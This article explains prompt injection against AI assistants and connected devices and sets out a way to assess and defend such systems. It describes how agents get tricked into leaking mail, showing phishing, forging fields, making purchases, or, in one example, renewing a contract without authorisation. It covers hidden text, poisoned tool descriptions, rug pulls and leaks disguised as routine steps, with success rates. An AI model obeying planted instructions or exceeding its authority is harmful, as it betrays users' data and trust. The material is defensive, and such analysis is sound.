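# Prompt injection and data theft through AI applications and connected devices: how to assess and defend a system

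## What prompt injection is and why it leads to data theft

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The attacker places instructions in text, images or audio that the model processes, to make the model do something its developer or user did not intend. The attack does the most harm in applications that read outside material and can act on it, such as mail assistants, web browsers with a built-in model, coding tools and voice assistants that control household devices. One common result is data exfiltration, which means sending private data out of a system to someone who is not entitled to it.

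A demonstration against the mail program Superhuman shows how such an attack usually works. A user asks the built-in assistant to summarise recent mail. The assistant retrieves everything from the last hour, including a message from a stranger that the user has never opened. Following instructions in that message, the assistant copies the contents of the other messages into the web address of an image. When the user's browser tries to load the image, it sends those contents to the attacker. *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, published by the security company PromptArmor in January 2026 after Superhuman had fixed the flaw, reports that a single reply leaked partial contents of more than 40 emails without the user clicking on anything. PromptArmor sells protection against such flaws and so has an interest in finding them, but Superhuman took this one seriously and disabled the vulnerable features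 on the Monday after a Friday-night report.

### How instructions and data end up in one text

In such a product, the application assembles a context, which is everything the model reads at one time, and sends it to the model. The model has access to the inbox only through this context. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the sequence for an agent, a language model that repeatedly chooses actions, carries them out with tools and reads the results. A tool is a function the model can call, such as reading mail, fetching a web page or switching on a boiler.

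The context begins with the developer's instructions, which include a description of each tool. The application appends the user's request and sends the whole text to the model, which returns either a final answer or a tool call. If the model calls a tool, the application runs it, appends the result to the context and sends the longer text back. This repeats until the model returns a final answer. In the Superhuman case, the stranger's message entered the context as part of a tool result, alongside the user's private mail.

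Software then splits the context into tokens, short fragments of text, and passes them to the model as a single sequence. The developer Simon Willison (2025) writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that everything gets "glued together". Each token can influence what the model produces next, and no component checks whether a token came from someone with the authority to give instructions. The model follows an instruction because training has made it likely to continue the text as a helpful assistant would, and that tendency does not depend reliably on where the instruction came from.

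Choi and colleagues express this in a short formula. Write the model's output as LLM(I, D), where I stands for the instructions and D for the data. The data has a trusted part, D_T, which the tool itself generates (the sender's address on an email, say), and an untrusted part, D_U, which outsiders can write (the body of the email). The attacker embeds some text, D_A, in the untrusted part. An injection of instructions has succeeded when

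LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ‖ D_A)) ≈ LLM(I ‖ D_A, (D_T, D_U))

where ‖ means that one text contains the other. In words: the model behaves almost as it would if the attacker's text had stood among the developer's or the user's own instructions. The notation keeps I and D tidily apart, which is exactly what the real context fails to do. The same weakness runs through the data itself. A model may take something in the body of a message for a trusted field such as the sender's name, and then carry out the user's real request on the basis of a forged fact.

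Vendors now mark the parts of a model's context with role tags, which show where the developer's text, the user's text and the tool results begin and end. They train their models to give these parts different weights, and a model should treat a tool result as information, never as an instruction. But the tags are tokens in the same sequence as the text they mark, and Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models rely on them far less than this design requires. They built probes, simple classifiers that estimate, from a model's internal activity at each token, which role the model has assigned to that token. They trained the probes on identical web text wrapped in different tags, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the tags.

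Then they removed every tag from an ordinary conversation. The probe still assigned the model's own reasoning to the right role with an average probability of 83 percent, compared with 85 percent with the tags in place, so style alone was enough to identify the role. When they put text that sounded like a user inside a tool result, the probes for three models gave it a 79 to 88 percent probability of being user text.

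In a test of 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, attacks succeeded 2 percent of the time in the group where the probes measured the least confusion about roles, and 70 percent of the time in the group where they measured the most. The probes measure this confusion before the model produces any output, so it at least precedes the leak. It may not be the only cause, but the result explains why relabelling untrusted text more firmly has never solved the problem.

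### The first demonstrations, and what counts as prompt injection

The attack became widely known in September 2022, when Riley Goodside published experiments with GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model. The prompt asked for a translation from English into French, but the text to be translated told the model to ignore that request and output something else. GPT-3 followed the instruction in the text, even when the prompt warned that the text might contain tricks and told the model not to listen to them. Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" the next day in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, by analogy with an older attack on databases. Wikipedia credits Jonathan Cefalu of the company Preamble with reporting the flaw to OpenAI earlier, in May 2022, as "command injection".

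Three days after Willison's post, people began trying prompt injection on a recruitment startup's Twitter bot, which used GPT-3 to reply to any tweet that mentioned remote work. Users soon got it to reveal its instructions and post inappropriate messages.

In these early cases the attacker typed instructions into the application, which is direct prompt injection. The victim, if there is one, is usually the developer. Indirect prompt injection puts the instructions in outside content, such as an email or web page, that the system reads while serving an innocent user. *A Survey on the Safety and Security Threats of Computer-Using Agents* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction, between the user's own input and material the agent later retrieves from its environment. Most data theft from assistants is indirect because the attacker wants someone else's data.

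Jailbreaking is different from prompt injection, though it is often called by the same name. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get around the model's own rules, for instance to obtain advice that its maker trained it to refuse. Willison (2024) objected to the confusion. By his test, quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, an attack is prompt injection only if an application has joined trusted and untrusted text.

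The distinction between jailbreaking and prompt injection matters to anyone securing a product. A model that refuses every dangerous question can still forward a tax return to a stranger, because forwarding an email is a normal request for a mail assistant and the harm depends on who made the request. The terms are not used consistently, though. The vendor Pillar Security points out that two standard references, the OWASP list of top risks for language-model applications and MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, classify jailbreaking under prompt injection. A buyer who sees "prompt injection protection" on a product page should ask which attacks the seller means.

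### Moving the attacker out of the conversation

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi et al., 2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection and tested the attack on products available at the time. The attacker places instructions in content that the application will later read, without interacting with the application directly.

The most striking target was Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which ran on GPT-4 and could read the page the user had open in the Edge browser. Text on the page that was invisible to human visitors could steer it. In one session, a researcher played a journalist who asked about the weather. The assistant answered, moved on to friendly questions about work, obtained the user's name, and then pressed the user to follow a link that contained the name in its address. The hidden instructions were to persuade the user without arousing suspicion.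 They specified no technique, and the model came up with the small talk itself. Bing Chat also had a filter that ended the session when a user typed a known jailbreak, but the filter did not stop similar text that came from a web page.

To test attacks that needed more tools than Bing Chat had, the researchers built mock applications on GPT-4 with access to email, an address book, web addresses and a simple memory. In one attack, an email made the assistant forward that email to the user's contacts, so it could spread between inboxes like a computer worm. In another, the assistant fetched new instructions from the attacker's server with each user request. A third was an early case of memory poisoning, in which text planted in an assistant's stored memory influences later sessions. After the researchers reset the assistant, it behaved normally until the user asked it to look up the previous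 conversation, which put it back under the attacker's control.

GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, was harder to attack. A comment in a software package could influence its suggestions, but the effect was much weaker in larger programs.

Greshake and colleagues showed that these attacks were possible but reported no success rates. They planted the Bing Chat instructions in pages on their own machines and fed the mock applications prepared content. Later reports of vulnerabilities in commercial products have provided stronger evidence. Willison's 2025 list runs from ChatGPT in April 2023 through Slack, Amazon Q and several Google products to Microsoft 365 Copilot in June 2025. Vendors fixed nearly all of these promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data left, but the model remained as susceptible to injected instructions as before. Practitioners therefore pay attention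 to what Willison calls the lethal trifecta, the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out, which a mail assistant has from the day it ships.

### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack on programs that query databases in a language called SQL. A carelessly written program builds a query by joining its own text to whatever a visitor types into a form. If the form asks for a user name, the visitor can type characters that end the name and begin a new command, which the database will run. In Willison's example, the new command deletes the table of users.

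The standard remedy for SQL injection is the parameterised query. The program sends the database a command containing a placeholder and sends the visitor's text separately, as the placeholder's value. The database never interprets that value as a command, whatever it contains. This prevents the whole class of attack, so the programmer doesn't have to foresee each one.

In 2022 Willison hoped for a way to call a model with the instructions in one parameter and the data in another. A reader, Niel Thiart, pointed out that OpenAI's text-davinci-edit-001 model already took an instruction and an input separately. Attacks placed in the input still worked. Separating the two in the programming interface does not help if the model still follows instructions in the data. By April 2023 Willison had concluded that this separation was "extremely difficult, if not impossible" to achieve with the design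 of language models at the time.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has gone further and warned against comparing prompt injection to SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post of 8 December 2025, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, calls the comparison dangerous because security staff who know SQL injection will expect a similar fix. A model does not separate data from instructions and only predicts the next token. Training a model to prefer its instructions, marking the data, and scanning for attacks all try to impose a distinction that the underlying technology lacks, and David C thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever fully mitigate the problem.

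The post instead proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that an attacker without those privileges tricks into using them on the attacker's behalf. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that a language model stays confusable, so the designer should assume that an attacker who gets text into the context may be able to do anything the model's tools allow. Safeguards then have to sit outside the model, in ordinary code that limits what it can do, and several designs try to restore a boundary there. If the system's owner cannot accept the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong component.

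In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), an article about its browser agent, OpenAI acknowledges that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Poireault's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (June 2026) reports the same view from Ariel Fogel, a researcher at Pillar Security. Fogel added that a successful injection used to produce a bad answer but can now set off a chain of actions.

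OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that most known attempts to extract secrets through ChatGPT fail because the model refuses. But it also describes an email attack, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that succeeded in half of the trials when the user made a suitable request.

*What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) reports a reassuring result. Irarrázaval invited the public to email an assistant and try to make it reveal a secret file. More than 6,000 messages arrived, and the file never leaked. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6, a model that Anthropic had trained to resist injection, and its only other protection was a short list of rules in its prompt. This result would have been hard to imagine three years earlier, but the conditions favoured the defence. Irarrázaval had told the assistant not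 to reply to emails, so the senders learned little from their failures. After about 500 messages, the assistant also noted in its memory that it was probably the subject of a security exercise. An assistant that receives a single well-made message in a quiet inbox has less warning of an attack.

### How an assistant reaches a device

A hijacked agent can do more than steal data. In a demonstration that OpenAI published with its December 2025 post, a user asked the browser agent to write an out-of-office reply. While working on this, the agent came across a planted email and instead sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation. An attacker may gain whatever access the account permits, which for many households now includes control of the boiler.

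A connected device is a physical device that sends data or takes commands over a network, such as a lock, camera, speaker or robot. A typical home device keeps a connection open to its manufacturer's servers, or to a hub in the house that relays messages for several devices. When the owner taps a button in the phone app, the app sends the server or hub a command with proof that it comes from the owner's account, and the server or hub passes the command to the device.

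Linking an assistant to that account gives the assistant's application a credential for the same service. The developer describes "switch on the heating" to the model as a tool, and a call to that tool then follows the same route as a tap on the phone. The device receives a valid command from an authorised account and cannot detect that a stranger's text prompted it. The attacker does not need to guess a password, break encryption or get within range of the house. Information can also come back over the same link, since an account that controls a camera or a thermostat can usually read data from it. Ye and colleagues cite a 2025 demonstration by Nassi and others in which an emailed invitation allowed attackers to locate the victim, exfiltrate data and turn on a boiler.

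## Listing what the system reads, holds and can do

Nobody can yet promise that a model will ignore a stranger's instructions, so an assessment starts from what those instructions could achieve if the model followed them. That depends on the system's permissions, which its owner can list before anyone tests a single attack:

1. For each input, meaning anything that can put text, images or sound into the context: who can write to it?
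2. For each store of private data that the system can read: what would it cost to lose?
3. For each tool: what does it change, and can anyone change it back?

### Inputs and the people who can write to them

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, sorts inputs into trusted prompts (from the developer and the user), untrusted tool results, and supply-chain data, which includes training data and the documents an application retrieves to help it answer. These categories are too coarse for an inventory because parts of the same tool result may come from different sources. In a payment record, for example, the bank supplies the date and the payer writes the description.

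*How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes how the security firm Blue41 used that description field to attack the assistant in a test. Bunq is a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. The attacker only had to send the victim €0.02 with instructions in the description. When the victim later asked the assistant to show recent transactions, the application fetched the records, including that one, and placed them in the context. The assistant then showed the victim a phishing message that looked like the bank's own request to log in again. The message appeared inside the bank's app and could refer to the customer's real transactions, which an ordinary phishing email can't do.

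Bunq already had filters against injected instructions, but they missed this text because it looked like payment data when read on its own. Blue41 and the bank discussed keeping the description out of the context when a question doesn't require it, restricting links in answers and watching for unusual output. Blue41 later confirmed that the bank's changes fixed the vulnerability. This was a controlled demonstration by a company that sells monitoring for such assistants, so it shows that the attack was possible, not that criminals used it. Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes a similar attack through payment references at another bank, though in that demonstration the user's own prompt repeated some of the instructions.

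The assessor has to check who filled in each field the system reads. An inventory drawn from an architecture diagram would probably have missed the risk in bunq's transaction database by listing it as internal and therefore safe. Merchant details, support messages, uploaded documents and notes in a customer database need the same check. So does the assistant's own memory, since its contents return to the context later and may derive from anything the assistant has read. At this stage, it is enough to establish that attackers can write to a field. How they disguise instructions there is a separate matter.

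### What a store is worth and what a tool can do

A data store can be more sensitive than its name suggests. A mailbox, for example, receives password-reset links, so whoever can read it can take over other accounts. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, notes that reading sensitive data doesn't change the system that holds it, but a disclosure may be impossible to reverse. In its example, an agent reads customer cases and drafts replies. Requiring approval before a reply is sent controls only that message, and the records the agent has read may still leave by another permitted route.

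*ROPE* (2026), a paper on a defence against indirect prompt injection, usefully divides tools into state-changing and read-only. A state-changing tool alters the world outside the agent's context or sends data out of that context, and every other tool is read-only. Sending, paying, deleting and granting access all count as state-changing. Fetching a web page also counts if the model chooses the address, though many people would class it as read-only. The model can put private text in the address, as Superhuman's assistant did.

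The UK NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* advises treating an attacker with direct access to a tool as the worst case for that tool. OpenAI refines this with the "maximum completed effect", the most serious outcome an agent can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. If a payment tool allows €50 per call without approval, its maximum effect is €50 only if the agent cannot call it again.

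Some of what turns up in the inventory will have no purpose at all. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in the non-profit foundation's list of top risks, gives the name excessive agency to the weakness that lets a model's unexpected or manipulated output cause damage, whatever made the model go wrong. It has three usual causes:

- Excessive functionality: the developer wanted a tool that reads documents, and the one installed can delete them too. Or a plugin from an early trial is still connected.
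- Excessive permissions: a tool meant to read one user's files logs in with an account that can open everybody's.
- Excessive autonomy: the application carries out a high-impact action without asking anyone.

OWASP gives the example of a mail assistant that only needs to summarise messages, but whose plugin can also send them. The developer can choose a plugin that can't send, give the assistant read-only access to the mail service, or require the user to press "send" on every message. Read-only access is the most reliable option, because the mail service will block sending even if someone later installs a more capable plugin. Capping the number of messages sent per hour only limits the damage.

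An agent can have too much autonomy even when each of its permissions looks right. In an example from OpenAI's guide, an agent that processes invoices detects that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The supplier and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but nobody has authorised it to enter into a contract.

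Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in OWASP's 2026 list (Coker, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*). Practitioners' votes make up three-quarters of that ranking, so it is largely informed opinion. OWASP also consulted 7,714 recorded incidents, and both the votes and the incidents supported this rise, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the security vendor Invicti.

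Removing permissions that no task requires should come first, since the system can still do all its tasks without them. Decisions are harder for permissions that are each useful but become dangerous together.

### The lethal trifecta

The best-known rule for spotting such combinations is the lethal trifecta: private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. To steal data, an attacker has to get instructions to the model, the model has to have access to something worth stealing, and the result has to reach the attacker. If any one of these is missing, the theft fails, even if the model follows the injected instructions. An owner who relies on this rule therefore doesn't have to estimate how well the model resists attacks, which is a major advantage over relying on a filter.

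The removal has to be complete, though. "Private data" includes what the user has typed into the conversation and what the assistant remembers, as well as the connected accounts. The ways data can leave the system are even harder to list. Willison calls them "almost limitless", since any tool that makes a web request can send data out, and so can a link that the user clicks.

Combinations also form by accident. Many assistants accept tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets users connect "servers" from different suppliers, each offering a set of tools. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) examined 1,360 of these servers and found 121 with a tool that takes in outside content, 149 with one that reaches private data and 89 with one that reaches the network. Only two servers offered all three. Vetting each server separately would therefore rarely reveal the complete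 trifecta, even though a user might assemble it by installing three harmless-looking servers. The inventory has to cover the whole system as connected and be repeated whenever a tool is added.

A single server can be enough to expose private data. GitHub's official server could read private code and public issues, which anyone can file. It could also publish proposed changes where an attacker would see them.

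### Meta's Rule of Two

The trifecta covers theft only. An email that gets an assistant to delete a folder or unlock a door does its harm without any data leaving. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October of that year, widens the third part to take in such actions. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

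- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can have access to sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task requires all three, the agent should not work unsupervised. Its actions need a person's approval or some other reliable check.

In Meta's hypothetical example, a spam message instructs an assistant called Email-Bot to gather the contents of the user's inbox and forward them to the attacker. The developer can stop this attack by dropping any one of [A], [B] or [C]. Dropping [A] means the bot processes mail only from trusted senders. Dropping [B] means it runs only where there is no sensitive data, such as in a test environment, so it can't help with real mail. Dropping [C] means it sends mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft. For a working mail assistant, dropping [C] is usually the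 most practical option.

An agent may also change configuration partway through a session. It could research on the open web without access to internal systems, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before gaining that access. Any hostile text it read on the web may still be in its context after the switch, so it must also lose the ability to change anything important.

### Where the two rules fall short

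If an assistant can read web pages and open a door, a hostile page could make it open the door, even if the assistant has no access to mail or files. This assistant has two parts of the trifecta, since it takes in untrusted content and can send data out through web requests, but it passes that test because it holds no private data to steal. Under the Rule of Two, it appears to have [A] and [C], which is allowed, and Meta's original diagram labelled that overlap "safe".

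In the series of posts *Prompt injection*, Willison (2025) at first welcomed the Rule of Two because it covered changes of state. Willison objected to this overlap in an update, because untrusted input combined with the power to change state can do harm without any private data, and adding an exception would spoil the rule's simplicity. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that [B] covers access to any sensitive system, whether or not it holds private data. An agent without [B] may write and communicate freely, but only with systems that don't matter to its user's security, as in a tightly sealed test environment. Meta also changed the label on the overlaps from "safe" to "lower risk".

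The reply makes the rule work for the door, because a lock is a sensitive system. Permission to open it therefore involves both [B] and [C], and reading one untrusted web page adds the third property. But the rule then no longer counts three separate things, and the result depends on which systems the assessor calls sensitive, which the rule gives little help in deciding. An assessor might easily leave out a company's outgoing mailbox. *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?* (Heaton, 2026) describes how Inti De Ceukelaire, a researcher at the security company Intigriti, tricked customer-service chatbots that email transcripts to customers. Some of them didn't check who was asking, and De Ceukelaire, without needing any stolen data, got them to send what amounted to phishing mail to other people from the company's own trusted address.

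For actions, a simpler two-part test works better. A system is dangerous if untrusted content can reach the model and the model can call a tool whose misuse the owner could not accept.

Memory also complicates the Rule of Two, which applies within a session, with each new session starting from an empty context. If an assistant remembers past chats, its context is never quite empty, and text it read on a web page on Monday can return on Thursday, when it has different permissions. In a commentary on the site mbgsec, also titled *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a security researcher questions whether "change state" includes an agent's internal state and argues that it will have to for agents that keep lasting notes. The researcher also points out that private emails and hostile spam arrive in the same inbox, which makes [A] and [B] hard to separate.

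The bunq assistant exposes another gap, because it did its damage by answering, without calling a state-changing tool. A false login request inside a banking app is not a minor outcome, since a customer who obeys it becomes a route for data to leave. Yet Meta places misinformation in an agent's answer among the lower-consequence outcomes that the rule doesn't address.

### A household assistant

Suppose a family has an assistant that reads mail, calendar and web pages, remembers past chats, sends mail, and controls the lights, the boiler and the front-door lock. Its inventory looks like this.

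| Permission | Who can write to it | What a leak would cost | What it changes, and whether anyone can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read mail | Anyone who knows the address | A great deal: letters, bills, password-reset links | Nothing |
| Read calendar | Anyone whose invitation reaches it | Reveals when the house is empty | Nothing |
| Read web pages | Anyone who publishes a page | Little, as the pages are public | Sends a request; nobody can recall data placed in the address |
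| Remember past chats | The family and, indirectly, the writer of anything the assistant reads | Habits, health, names | Alters later sessions; the family can delete an entry if they notice it |
| Send mail | Not an input | Not a store | Speaks in the family's name; nobody can recall the message |
| Lights | Not an input | Little | Easy to reverse |
| Boiler | Not an input | Settings may suggest an absence | The setting is easy to reverse, a frozen pipe is not |
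| Door lock | Not an input | Shows whether the door is locked | Relocking is easy, but does not undo a burglary |

The assistant has every part of the trifecta and all three of Meta's properties. Below, "untrusted content" means any mail, invitation or web page from outside the family.

| Dangerous combination | What an attacker could achieve | Permission to remove | What the family loses |
|---|---|---|---|
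| Untrusted content + private data + sending mail (trifecta) | Private letters go to a stranger | Sending without approval: the assistant drafts, a person sends | Replies while everyone is busy or asleep |
| Untrusted content + private data + opening web addresses (trifecta) | Private text leaves inside a web address | Opening any address outside an allow-list | Research on unfamiliar sites, and following links in mail |
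| Untrusted content + sending mail (harmful action) | Friends receive phishing mail from the family's address | Sending without approval, as above | As above |
| Untrusted content + door lock (harmful action) | The door opens for a burglar | Unlocking; locking can stay | Letting in a guest through the assistant |
| Untrusted content + boiler (harmful action) | No heat in a frost, or full heat in an empty house | Any setting outside a range fixed in the boiler's own controls | Very little |
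| Untrusted content + memory (delayed attack) | Planted text waits for a later session | Saving memories without confirmation | Preferences that the assistant picks up unprompted |

Lights are not on the second list because the worst likely result is annoyance, although a family with someone unsteady on the stairs might include them. Scoring devices more carefully is a separate task.

The owner should first remove the assistant's ability to unlock the door, because misusing it could cause the worst physical harm and the family already has keys and a phone app. Limiting the boiler controls has almost no downside. Requiring approval before the assistant sends mail addresses two rows of the table, but data can still be stolen through a less visible route as long as the assistant can open any web address.

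Removing untrusted content would clear every entry in the table, but the assistant could no longer read a message from the plumber or look up a train. Restricting it to mail from known contacts would help only partly, since an attacker can take over a contact's account. Cutting off private data would also defeat the purpose for a family that bought the assistant to manage its mail. Limiting actions and exits therefore sacrifices the least usefulness, but it requires more approvals, and Meta warns that users may confirm them blindly.

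Even with all these cuts, a hostile email could still make the assistant tell the family that a locksmith is due at three and that somebody should let him in.

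## Checking the ways hostile instructions get in

An inventory lists the inputs an attacker can write to. A reviewer then has to work out what hostile content would look like in each one, and whether anybody would notice it. Searching for commands, such as text telling the assistant to disregard its instructions, finds only the crudest attacks, which the best current models mostly ignore. The table sorts attacks by what a reviewer must look for, and a single attack may combine several rows.

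| What to look for | How it works | What it needs | How it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text that people cannot see | The model receives text that the screen does not display | Software that passes the hidden text on | The model's input differs from the visible page |
| Hostile tool descriptions | A supplier puts instructions in the text that explains a tool | A connected tool from outside | Odd wording, or a description that has changed since approval |
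| Leaks that look routine | A page presents the leak as a technical step in the task | Private data, and a tool that can send it | An ordinary call with an extra value or unfamiliar address |
| False data | Outside text imitates a trusted field, such as a sender's name | A decision that depends on that field | The agent does the right task with the wrong facts |
| Instructions in pieces | The agent combines fragments that look harmless alone | Long outside content | Labelled passages and a request to combine them |
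| Planted memories | The assistant stores outside text and retrieves it later | Memory that outlasts a session | An action with no cause in the current session |
| Steering by a provider | A seller's product text directs the assistant's advice | An assistant that makes recommendations | Advice that changes with the seller's text |

Most studies of these attacks report an attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attacker achieves their goal. The rate means little without the number of attempts allowed, because an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and revises the attack after each failure, will succeed more often than someone who tries once.

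### Text that people cannot see

A document can hide instructions from people in white text on a white background, speaker notes or a hidden spreadsheet column. The model may still read them, because it often receives plain text extracted from the file, without the colours and sizes that made some of it invisible. The hidden text that steered Bing Chat in 2023 worked this way. A model that reads images may also pick up lettering too small or faint for a person to notice. Instructions can also enter through cameras and microphones, as printed signs or speech.

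Attackers can also use invisible or misleading characters. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to systems that use the Model Context Protocol, lists zero-width spaces, marks that change text direction, and look-alike letters. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examines a set of invisible characters that can conceal instructions in a tool's description, so that the person approving the tool sees only harmless text but the model also receives the instructions.

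The reviewer should save exactly what the application sends to the model and compare it with what a person sees. For an image, that means saving the copy the model receives, after any cropping or shrinking. Some differences will be harmless, since web pages often contain image descriptions for blind readers that aren't displayed. If no task needs the hidden text, the application can remove it before sending the input to the model. The browser agents that Choi and colleagues examined do this with invisible parts of a page.

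Hiding text keeps people from noticing it but does not in itself make a model more likely to follow it. In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) hid instructions in a web page's code, and all 20 attempts on each of three models failed, though they tested only one wording. Hidden text also need not contain an instruction. Choi and colleagues mention an attack by Zhang and others that hid invented work experience in résumés to mislead software that screens applicants.

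### Descriptions supplied with tools

A Model Context Protocol server supplies the descriptions of its own tools, and the application copies them into the model's context. A hostile supplier can put instructions in a description, for example to read a private file and pass its contents to another tool. The poisoned tool never has to run, because its description is already in the context when the model chooses a tool.

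Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, measured how often tool poisoning works. They connected agents to a hostile server and a legitimate server with tools for files and web requests, and planted a secret for the agents to find. They ran 45 attack scenarios on 18 models and 12 frameworks (ready-made software for building agents). They counted an attack as successful if the agent made any hostile call, and 22.9 percent of attacks succeeded. The secret demonstrably reached the researchers' server in only 255 of the 2,113 successful cases, largely because many of the hostile tools recorded the call without sending anything.

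The choice of model mattered most. Attacks succeeded 0.4 percent of the time against Claude Fable 5, 1.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.8, 12.4 percent against GPT-5.5 and 49.7 percent against Amazon Nova Pro. The lowest figures are encouraging, but the scenarios came from published techniques, which may have been in some models' training data, and the researchers did not adapt them to each model. In four of the ten successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the model identified the prompt injection but made the hostile call anyway, so a reviewer who finds an injection warning in a log should check what the agent did next.

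Frameworks added little protection. Attacks succeeded between 23.4 and 26.1 percent of the time on nine of the twelve, and no framework deliberately checked the descriptions. Shaikh and Montaruli filed five reports with four organisations, which rejected all five. Microsoft replied that the attacker must already control the server and that its documentation treats servers as trusted. This leaves whoever installs a server to vet it.

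Searching the descriptions for suspicious phrases catches only some of these attacks. A simple scanner that looked for commands, encoded text and unusual length rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios. It also flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions, 6 of them because they named another tool. It missed instructions phrased as policy, written in another language or placed outside the description. Attacks in Chinese or German that presented the leak as a compliance step succeeded 66 percent of the time. The attack that relied on Unicode encoding failed in all 209 runs.

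A poisoned description can also alter a single value without changing the sequence of calls. *Subverting Tool Arguments* (2026) describes a public test set, MCPTox, whose 84 poisoned tools each overwrite one argument of a call to another tool. Suppose a user asks the assistant to email a landlord. The log shows one email, as expected, but the address is wrong. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, attacks on call parameters had the highest success rate of any class, at 51.9 percent. The reviewer therefore has to check which tools ran and compare the values in each call with the user's request.

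Checking a tool only at installation isn't enough, because its description can change after the user has approved it. *ECLIPSE* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this attack, known as a "rug pull", from tools that are hostile when published. The remedy is to store a fingerprint of each description at approval, check the description against it whenever the server sends the tool list again, and stop if the description has changed. None of the twelve frameworks did this.

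### Leaks that look like routine work

An attacker can leave an instruction in plain view if it looks like part of the job. Rahman and Kim tested this on six models, using agents that had to summarise a web page. Each agent held a secret token and a rule against sending it anywhere except one trusted address. The attacker controlled only the page. Each hostile page had a clean counterpart. An attack counted as successful only if the agent kept the token secret when reading the clean page and leaked it when reading the hostile one.

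In 200 trials of ten kinds of attack, including direct commands, fake policies and appeals to urgency, gpt-4o never leaked the token. Among weaker models, gpt-4o-mini leaked it in 10 percent of trials and the small open model Llama 3.1 8B in 19.5 percent. The researchers then tried technical pretexts. Some pages presented the token as a value that the output had to include, and others gave the attacker's address a name resembling the trusted one. With these pretexts, gpt-4o leaked the token in 40 percent of trials, including every trial in which the page presented it as an integrity signature or a configuration value.

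Small changes in wording greatly changed the success rate. Five paraphrases of the integrity-signature page had success rates that ranged from 0 to 100 percent and averaged 52 percent. An attacker who tried three of them would succeed at least once about 96 percent of the time. But 13 new pages built around other pretexts failed in all 130 trials, so a page already known to work is valuable to an attacker.

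Gpt-4o apparently followed requests that looked like part of its task and ignored those that didn't. The pretexts do not seem to have worked by persuading it to give up a secret. When Rahman and Kim removed the confidentiality rule in a separate run, the open requests still failed, and success with the pretexts rose only from 31.9 to 38.1 percent, which is within the normal variation between runs. Pages that called the token a credential failed every time.

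These results need updating, since gpt-4o dates from 2024 and the other five models are also old. The ChatGPT product resisted all 48 valid attempts, but the researchers could not tell why. The closest evidence on newer models comes from tests of other attacks. Poisoned tool descriptions worked against Claude Fable 5 in 0.4 percent of attempts, and instructions split into fragments worked against GPT-5.6-Luna in 8.6 percent. The newest models are probably much harder to fool, but those tests did not use the same pretexts.

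The successful pages read like dull technical documentation. The clearest sign of the leak is that the outgoing call contains a private value the task does not need.

### False data without an instruction

Choi and colleagues removed the instruction altogether. In their notation, the instructions I stay untouched and the attacker's text D_A still sits in the untrusted data D_U, but the model behaves as if it belonged to the trusted data D_T:

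LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ‖ D_A)) ≈ LLM(I, (D_T ‖ D_A, D_U))

Tools return records whose fields are separated by quotation marks, brackets or line breaks. An attacker can imitate these separators in the body of an email so that a second email, from someone the user trusts, seems to begin halfway through. Conventional software prevents this by marking punctuation inside a field as plain text, but a language model may ignore the marks. In tests on six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, forged fields in JSON, a common data format, succeeded 31 to 43 percent of the time despite the marks. With GPT-5.2, forgeries with the wrong punctuation worked about as well. The attacker needs to know roughly how the agent's data is formatted, but can often learn this from published code or by running the agent.

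The attack also worked on real products. In one demonstration, a product review contained an imitation "Read more" button labelled with the number that the browser agent had assigned to the "Buy now" button. An agent asked to summarise the reviews clicked "Buy now" and made a purchase. Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser were all vulnerable. Claude in Chrome asked for permission first, but did not tell the user which button it was about to click.

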